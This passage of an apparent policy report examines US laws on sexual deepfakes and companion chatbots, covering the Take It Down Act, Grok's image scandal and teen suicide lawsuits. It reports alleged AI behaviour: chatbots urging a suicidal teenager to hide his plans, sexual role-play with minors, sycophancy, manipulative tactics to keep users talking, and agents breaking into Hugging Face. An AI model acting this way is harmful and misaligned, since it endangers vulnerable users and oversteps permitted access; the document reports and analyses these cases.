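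Surveys give a closer picture of what happens in schools. Thorn, a non-profit that also sells software for detecting abuse images, asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 about deepfake nudes. About 6% said they had been victims, and about 13% knew a victim personally. In an earlier Thorn survey, roughly one in ten children aged 9 to 17 said that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. The 13% and one-in-ten figures aren't rates of abuse, because a whole year group may know about the same incident. The 6% figure is a direct measure, but it is based on around 70 people, and some victims never find out. Even if the true share were half as large, about a million Americans in that age group would be victims.

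### From bill to law

Cruz introduced the bill on 18 June 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. His main partner was Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Take It Down Act*, by the American anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, lists the House sponsors as Maria Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat. Senator Cory Booker temporarily held up the bill because he thought some of its language was vague and its criminal penalties were too broad. Beck writes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that Booker gave way under public pressure.

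The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Cruz reintroduced it in January, and the Senate passed it unanimously again on 13 February 2025, as IAPP's *Take It Down Act* records. Melania Trump then took up the cause, and in early March she met Berry, Mani and other victims at the Capitol. The president praised the bill in his address to Congress the next day. The House approved it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2. Thomas Massie, one of the two Republicans who voted against it, called it a slippery slope.

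The Senate had passed the bill twice before the first lady spoke for it in public, so her support cannot explain the Senate's votes. Her support probably mattered more in the House, where the leadership decides which bills get a vote.

### What the Act prohibits and requires

The criminal part of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has separate rules for deepfakes and real photographs. To convict someone of publishing a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

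- the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

For a real photograph of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew or should have known the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, rather than that the person did not consent. If the victim is a minor, the test is whether the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime, with lower maximums for deepfakes (18 and 30 months). Agreeing to the making of a picture, or sending it to one person, does not count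 as consent to its publication.

Two definitions limit the Act's scope. Its definition of "intimate visual depiction" comes from a 2022 federal law and covers images that show bare genitals, the pubic area, the anus, a woman's nipples or sexually explicit conduct. The Act therefore doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini. A deepfake counts only if a reasonable person, looking at the whole image, could not tell it from a real one.

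The criminal provisions applied immediately, while platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. To have an image removed, a victim or someone authorised to act for her must send a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and to sites that publish nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. NCMEC runs an older, unrelated service, also called Take It Down, which helps people remove images of themselves from before they turned 18.

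The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The Act also lets the FTC enforce this duty against non-profits, which are normally outside its jurisdiction.

### Objections to the removal duty

Most critics accept that the abuse is serious and direct their objections at the removal duty. Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Critics worry that it gives platforms an incentive to remove nearly everything. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a fine, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Platforms also have thousands of requests to handle and only two days to decide on each. Someone who wants to suppress an embarrassing but lawful picture could exploit this. Unlike American copyright law, which has a similar system, the Act does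 not let the uploader contest a removal or make people liable for knowingly false notices. The removal duty also omits the exception for matters of public concern that appears in the criminal provisions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that also works on frontier AI, defended the bill in its *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), arguing that it is narrowly tailored and restricts speech with little or no expressive value. This is a good defence of the criminal provisions but a much weaker one of the removal duty, because false notices would be aimed at other kinds of speech. A better defence of the duty is that victims need fast removal. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, from NNEDV, a network of American groups against domestic violence, points out that delay adds to the harassment and to the threat to a victim's job, housing and safety. A platform that waited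 for both sides to argue their case would often act too late. But Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and still let uploaders appeal afterwards, or penalised people who lie in a removal request.

The Act exempts email but not private messaging, and a service with end-to-end encryption cannot see what its users send. Digital-rights groups fear that such services will weaken their encryption to comply. Defenders of the Act can answer that the removal duty covers only images "published" on a platform, which arguably excludes private messages, and that the FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply". Both readings are plausible, but neither is explicit in the text. An explicit exemption for private messaging would have settled the matter.

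Some critics also expect the government to enforce the law selectively. They can point to Trump's address to Congress, in which he said he would use the bill himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". He dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners later that month. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for a federal criminal law, welcomed the criminal provisions but warned that the removal duty was open to misuse. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) wrote to companies of many kinds, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Discord and Reddit. Such letters take little effort, so the FTC's choice of whom to fine will be better evidence of whether it enforces the law even-handedly.

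### The first prosecutions

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio. From December 2024 to June 2025 he harassed at least six women. He made pornographic videos that appeared to show one of them with her father, sent them to her colleagues, and demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers. He also made sexual images with the faces of boys from his neighbourhood. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. Beck reports that one victim could recognise the fakes of her because they looked glossy and the body was not hers. Strahler still pleaded guilty, so the Act's requirement of realism did not prevent his conviction.

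In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His conviction under the Act was for deepfakes of adults, which carry at most two years. At least 13 of the 15 years were therefore for cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, which were already federal crimes before the Act.

Two later cases depend more on the Act. In May 2026 prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, only with publishing deepfakes. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Shannon posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women and Hernandez about 113 albums showing about 50, some of them private individuals. Each man faces up to two years in prison. In June the government used the Act for the first time to seize web domains.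 According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com held hundreds of thousands of fake images of famous women, and French police made an arrest in Nice. In September New York prosecutors took down 12 more sites, which showed 1,200 people, according to Cole (2026) in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*.

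All of these defendants and sites published on a large scale or harassed people for months. Beck doubts that the Act will be as effective against a single classmate or former boyfriend who makes a few images, and experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that such prosecutions are getting harder. The Act's removal requirement would probably have helped the girls in Aledo and Westfield more than the threat of prison.

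The FTC has also tried to use the removal duty against the makers of the tools. It announced that it had sent warning letters to 12 nudify companies because they appeared to give victims no way to request removal. But if the missing request process is the only violation, a company could add a form to its website and go on selling the service.

### Grok and the laws on toolmakers

The largest episode began in late December 2025. Users of X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit the photograph in almost any public post if asked in a reply. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results where the women and their followers could see them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in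 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, so the number of victims is unknown.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

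The Take It Down Act was of little use in this case. Its removal requirement would not take effect for another four months. Many of the images showed women in swimwear or underwear, which the act's definition of an intimate depiction does not cover. It was also unclear who had "knowingly published" an image that a chatbot posted at a stranger's request.

On 13 January, with the scandal at its height, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the bill would let a person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it, if the defendant knew the person had not consented or recklessly ignored the lack of consent. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Labelling the image as fake would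 not be a defence. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, praises the bill in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* for protecting victims without censorship. The bill leaves decisions about liability to courts, which have longer to decide than the 48 hours the Take It Down Act gives platforms to remove an image.

The House has not voted on it. Its best-known House sponsor is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat whom some expect to run for president in 2028. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that Republican leaders held the bill back to deny her a success. Ocasio-Cortez has also said that it is frozen because her name is on it (DeFrank, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, 2026). Both accounts come from unnamed sources or people with an interest in the story. In November, Paris Hilton went to the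 Capitol to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). She says there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

Some states have gone further and made the suppliers of the tools liable. California's AB 621, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, extends a 2019 law that let victims sue the people who made or shared sexual deepfakes. Victims can now also sue businesses that knowingly help, for up to $250,000. A company that provides a nudify site with essential services, such as hosting or payments, risks liability if it continues for 30 days after receiving notice. These companies are often easier to sue than the sites' operators, many of whom are anonymous or abroad. In July 2026 Chiu took a similar approach, demanding that Apple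 and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores.

Minnesota has banned nudification technology altogether, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification apps and Grok's part in the abuse but thinks xAI is right that the ban is far too broad. Such a ban is hard to write because a general image editor can produce both nudes and holiday pictures, and the law has to prohibit the first use without outlawing the editor.

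| Law | Who is liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal provisions | Individuals | Publishing intimate images, or threatening to |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms | Failing to remove images within 48 hours |
| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | Individuals | Making, sharing or seeking sexual deepfakes |
| California's AB 621 | Individuals and businesses | Making or sharing them, or knowingly helping |
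| Minnesota's ban | Providers of the technology | Making nudification available |

### An older campaign

Legislators were working on intimate images long before they had heard of frontier AI. New Jersey passed the first state law on the subject in 2004, and 48 states had one by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Virginia and California extended theirs to deepfakes in 2019. In Congress, Representative Jackie Speier proposed a federal criminal law in 2016, and a 2022 law let victims sue over real images. The Take It Down Act takes its central definition from that 2022 law and adds its crimes to a section of the Communications Act of 1934. The independent-growth hypothesis predicts this kind of borrowing from older statutes.

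The order of events also suggests that deepfakes did not simply displace catastrophic risk as a concern. Cruz introduced the bill in June 2024, when SB 1047 was still moving through the California legislature, and the Senate first passed it before Trump had revoked Biden's order. AI made the old problem much more common and led to new victims whose names the public knew, but the campaign and most of its legal ideas already existed.

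An older cause can still take attention from a newer one, but the Take It Down Act needed little time on the floor or among the leadership, which Baumgartner and Jones treat as the scarce resource. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, which takes minutes, and the House used a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes. The Act did take some of the White House's attention, but the administration had revoked the frontier rules in its first week and was unlikely to have used that attention to restore them.

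ARI's support for the Act offers a little evidence of rechannelling. However, other people wrote the bill, and ARI's memorandum dates from April 2025, after the Senate had passed the bill twice. The Act also contains no testing, audit or incident-reporting duty of the kind that frontier-risk groups want.

The evidence for selective blocking is stronger but mixed. Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Snap and X all endorsed the Take It Down Act, as the hypothesis predicts for a law that costs large companies little. The DEFIANCE Act would put liability mainly on individual users, but it has stalled, apparently because of party rivalry, which none of the four hypotheses includes. Minnesota's law restricts what an AI company may let its product do, and xAI went to court over it. The industry may therefore care less about a bill's subject than about whether it regulates the model or the person using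 it.

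## Teen suicides and companion chatbots: what the cases and studies show

It is much harder to establish why a teenager died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot than to assign blame for a sexual deepfake, which somebody makes and publishes. Parents have sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT over such deaths. Character.AI is a companion chatbot, built for continuing, humanlike relationships, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people use in the same way. The best-known cases concern Sewell Setzer III, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine. None of them has reached a jury, so most of what the public knows comes from the families' complaints, which quote the parts of the chat logs that support their claims.

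### The Character.AI cases

Setzer, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. The app lets people talk to characters, most of them created by other users, and Setzer spent much of his time with one modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She alleges that the character professed love for him, took part in sexual role-play, brought up suicide more than once and, in their last exchange, urged him to come home to it. The company replied that Setzer had rewritten the most explicit messages himself, as the app allowed users to do.

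Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders weeks earlier in a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to Courthouse News. Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment. Its lawyers compared the case to earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

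On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give her a remedy, so Conway made no finding about why Setzer died. According to the Free Speech Center, she wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed, and she let the claims against Google proceed. Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

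*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that Conway gave the constitutional issue only a cursory analysis, although courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The parties settled on undisclosed terms in January 2026, before an appeals court had decided the issue. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning useful, but it does not bind them.

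Juliana Peralta, from Thornton, Colorado, started using chatbots at 13 and died within a year, according to McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. She died in November 2023, three months before Setzer, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. They allege that characters on Character.AI drew her into sexual conversations, and that she repeatedly told one of them, Hero, that she felt suicidal. According to the complaint, Hero offered sympathy and encouragement but did not end the conversation or direct her to a crisis line such as 988, which anyone in the United States can call or text.

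The legal claims were much the same as Garcia's: defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Character.AI said it took its users' safety seriously, and Google said it had not designed or managed the app. This case was also part of the January settlement, which came before any court had tested the family's account of the logs.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant within a few months, and that it discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a note. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly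 urged him to keep the sign hidden. It also allegedly told him that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam chose to show.

The family's lawyers counted 377 messages that OpenAI's systems had flagged for self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they argue the company could have stopped these conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. The complaint makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died.

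*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI blames Adam's misuse of the platform. The company points out that its terms required parental consent for minors and prohibited users from getting around safeguards. It also says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years. OpenAI could still be liable even if all of this is true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and do harm in the next. A jury would also have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen that a distressed teenager would ignore its terms.

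That decision may be a long way off. In February 2026 a judge joined Raine to 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge could take over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Raines opposed the move and OpenAI supported it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced a suit over the death of another boy, 15-year-old Mathias Habib from Lebanon. The families were still in the San Francisco court at the start of December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

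The lawyers' backgrounds support the independent-growth hypothesis. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which brought Garcia's case with Tech Justice Law, opened in 2021 to sue social media companies. In a memorandum to the San Francisco court, the two firms wrote that they apply ordinary product-liability law to technology companies. They had a legal theory and experience from the social media lawsuits before the first chatbot death became public.

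### How a chatbot might make a crisis worse

The families describe several chatbot features that could have made the conversations dangerous. The most familiar is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Companies train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so training can make a model sycophantic. This can be dangerous when a user has concluded that life is pointless. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, because it flattered people and validated negative emotions. The update came out two weeks after he died and cannot have affected him, but it shows that the company could accidentally make a model more sycophantic and release it.

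Memory may strengthen the effect. ChatGPT can store personal details and use them in later conversations, which makes its answers more relevant and can make it seem like a friend who knows the user well. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate that chatbot memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Romantic role-play adds a different problem because a model playing a character is supposed to stay within the story, while a teenager may use the story to talk about real intentions. In Setzer's last exchange, for example, an invitation to come home could be an ordinary romantic line in the story but mean something else to a suicidal boy.

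The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is the best-supported mechanism because OpenAI has acknowledged it. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. A model bases each reply on the preceding text, so hundreds of messages in one tone can outweigh what it learned in training. It might recommend a crisis line the first time a user mentions suicide but give a harmful answer much later, which a short test before release would miss.

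The most serious allegation is that companies designed their products to keep people talking. The Raines' lawyers cite two changes to OpenAI's instructions for its models. In May 2024 the company replaced a rule to refuse discussions of self-harm with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April.

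The timing fits the lawyers' account, but it would also fit a boy whose condition was getting worse for other reasons. The first change also has a justification unrelated to profit, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. Evidence from companion apps is stronger. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 conversations in which users of such apps tried to say goodbye. In more than a third, the app tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or used another manipulative tactic. In experiments with adults, these replies made people stay and send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye.

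### What teenagers use and what testers found

Most American teenagers now use chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one every day. About a third of users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn and found that 64% used chatbots, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI, a companion app. The gap between 72% and 9% is partly because Common Sense Media asked whether teenagers had ever tried a companion, but some respondents probably also counted general assistants. The share who use a dedicated companion app is likely far below 72%.

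McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those said the advice helped. People can be wrong about what helps them, but those who reported being helped far outnumber those in the lawsuits.

Researchers posing as minors have recorded many harmful responses from chatbots. In 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours on Character.AI using accounts registered to children and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, posed as a troubled teenager to ten therapy and companion bots and asked each to endorse six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school. The bots endorsed the ideas in 19 of the 60 cases, and none opposed all six. Campaigners looking for harm will steer conversations towards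 it, so their count doesn't show how often an ordinary child would encounter it. Clark's test is more informative because he put the same ideas to every bot, though ten bots is a small sample.

### One million users a week and the problem of base rates

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time, have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company also tested its models on difficult conversations about self-harm, choosing both the test and the standard for passing it. Its newest model gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

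The 1.2 million figure measures how many suicidal people talk to ChatGPT, not whether talking to it helps or harms them. Suicidal thoughts are common. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20% of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. In a September 2025 interview, Altman reasoned that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of those who died had talked to it. His estimate assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that rate.

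Case reports have the same limitation. If about two-thirds of teenagers use chatbots, then about two-thirds of those who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on the risk. The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative, because parents sue when they find disturbing logs, and nobody sues over a conversation that prevented a death. It is also impossible to tell from a log what would have happened without the chatbot, such as whether Adam would have confided in his brother or in nobody.

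A chat log can establish how the chatbot behaved. If the Raines' quotations are accurate and in context, ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal child to hide his plans, and OpenAI had reason to fix that whether or not it contributed to his death. Legislators can reasonably act on this kind of evidence, but it does not show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

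Most controlled studies of chatbot use have studied adults, and they measure loneliness or mood rather than suicide. One of the largest early experiments, by MIT and OpenAI (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice, with different kinds of conversation. At the end of the study, those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. However, participants chose how long to spend on it each day, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

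Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of a companion's personality. In trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but grew more attached to them. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social wellbeing. This is what one would expect if people were becoming dependent, and it supports the families' claim that design matters.

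The evidence for benefits is strongest over short periods. In other experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a 2026 experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues, nearly 300 new university students spent two weeks either texting a supportive chatbot every day, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or keeping a brief journal. Only those who texted another student became clearly less lonely.

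Two studies bear more directly on mental illness. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, a weakness it shares with the lawsuits. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed with clinicians' help, with 210 adults. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half in four weeks, far more than among people on a waiting list. But staff monitored Therabot's messages for safety, and nobody was monitoring ChatGPT's messages when Adam Raine talked to it at night.

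Together, the studies suggest that a companion chatbot's effect depends on the product, how much people use it and what else they have in their lives. They offer little guidance about suicidal 14-year-olds, because researchers cannot ethically assign them to an untested chatbot.

### Investigations and product changes

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Forty-four attorneys general then warned the main AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm, enforced age limits and made money from engagement. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. On 16 September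 Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. State legislatures soon passed laws on these chatbots.

The companies made several of their largest changes within a day of some public pressure.

| Date | Pressure | Company's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI describes new crisis-line messages and stricter filters for minors |
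| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards can weaken and promises parental controls |
| 16 September 2025 | Senate hearing | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages |
| 28–29 October 2025 | Senators propose banning companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |

OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI added age prediction in January 2026. It uses signals such as how old an account is and when its owner is active, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Users classified as minors get a filtered version, and adults can correct a mistake with a selfie.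 Teenagers misclassified as adults don't get the filtered version and have no reason to report the error.

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs and, in its public announcement, also mentioned legal and regulatory difficulties. Forty attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy because the company's limits for minors were voluntary and incomplete, and a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI has since found a buyer for the platform, and the sale terms exclude accounts of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion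 of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of misleading parents and other users about how safe ChatGPT was, and notes how closely the claims resemble those the states had made against Meta. The complaints also cover matters that frontier-risk campaigners care about. The states criticise OpenAI for rushing safety testing and for failing to give safety research the computing power it had promised. They also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

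These suits are some evidence of rechannelling, since the states use consumer-protection law to pursue child safety and the control of advanced agents together. They are at least evidence against simple displacement, because concern for children did not stop the attorneys general from taking up the control of advanced agents. But the states' legal strategy came from the fight with social media companies.

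### Is the harm overstated?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in Trump's White House, thinks people have drawn overly broad conclusions. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, he accepts that the deaths are tragedies but rejects general claims that AI is bad for children or is worsening their mental health. He associates the worst cases particularly with GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, other models of its generation. He also argues that the courts are already doing their job, since lawsuits pushed OpenAI to adopt age detection, parental controls and content limits. He warns that strict laws would drive some teenagers to foreign websites that run freely available models with few safeguards.

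ITIF, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, stresses what children could lose if chatbots were restricted. Chatbots are available at night and cost little, while more than 122 million Americans live in areas with too few mental-health professionals. ITIF opposes age checks for all users and considers talk of "addiction" misleading. But it supports requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, so it disagrees with the families mainly about how far the law should go.

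Ball and ITIF are right that the evidence does not show widespread harm to children. But a rare harm can still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. If ChatGPT made matters worse for only one in 10,000 of the people who discuss suicidal plans with it, that would be about 120 people a week. No study has measured the true rate, and the benefits could be larger. Lawsuits are a limited remedy because they usually begin after someone has died and depend on the family finding the chat logs. A bankrupt company, such as Character.AI, also cannot pay much compensation.

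In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht agrees with Ball that children will get around age limits, but argues that adults may also become vulnerable as chatbots grow more persuasive and learn more about their users. He doubts, however, that current systems are especially good at implanting delusions. He expects companies to favour narrow rules for children because these let them blame parents or schools when something goes wrong. Like Trippenbach and colleagues, he fears that such rules would use up the political pressure for broader regulation. To avoid that, he wants policymakers to use the concern about children to start writing rules for frontier AI in general, with government setting safety goals and licensing private organisations to enforce them.

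## The chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

States began to regulate companion chatbots before any court had decided who was responsible for the deaths of Setzer, Peralta and Raine. New York acted first, in May 2025, and California followed in October. Both laws mainly require operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human and to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. In 2026 the two states began to regulate how a chatbot may talk to a child. California also required risk assessments and audits, which frontier-risk campaigners have long wanted for advanced models.

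### New York's companion law

New York's legislature put its rules into a long budget bill that became law on 9 May 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), archived in AGORA, applies to "AI companions", systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. Such a system must remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without prompting and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An app that never asks unprompted questions about feelings seems to fall outside the definition. The law also exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT.

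Operators must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and for referring the user to a crisis service such as 988. They must also tell users they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues. Both duties apply to users of all ages, and the law has no special rules for children.

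Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a family in the Raines' position would gain no new right to sue. New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, which goes into a suicide prevention fund. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul reminded AI companies of the law in an open letter.

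### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The term covers any system with humanlike responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law exempts bots "used only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as simple voice assistants and video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects like mental health. The law probably covers ChatGPT, since people use it for much more than work.

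If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator also cannot offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include crisis referrals, and the operator must publish its details online.

New York's law focuses on detecting what the user writes, while California's also covers the chatbot's replies. That difference matters in a case like Adam Raine's, where a rule that only required referrals might have changed little. OpenAI says ChatGPT did urge him to seek help, and his parents mainly complain about the other things it told him.

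When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The last duty applies only to "visual material" and statements that the child should engage in sexual conduct, so it may not cover written role-play of the kind Setzer's mother described. The law doesn't require operators to find out who is a minor, which gives them an incentive not to ask.

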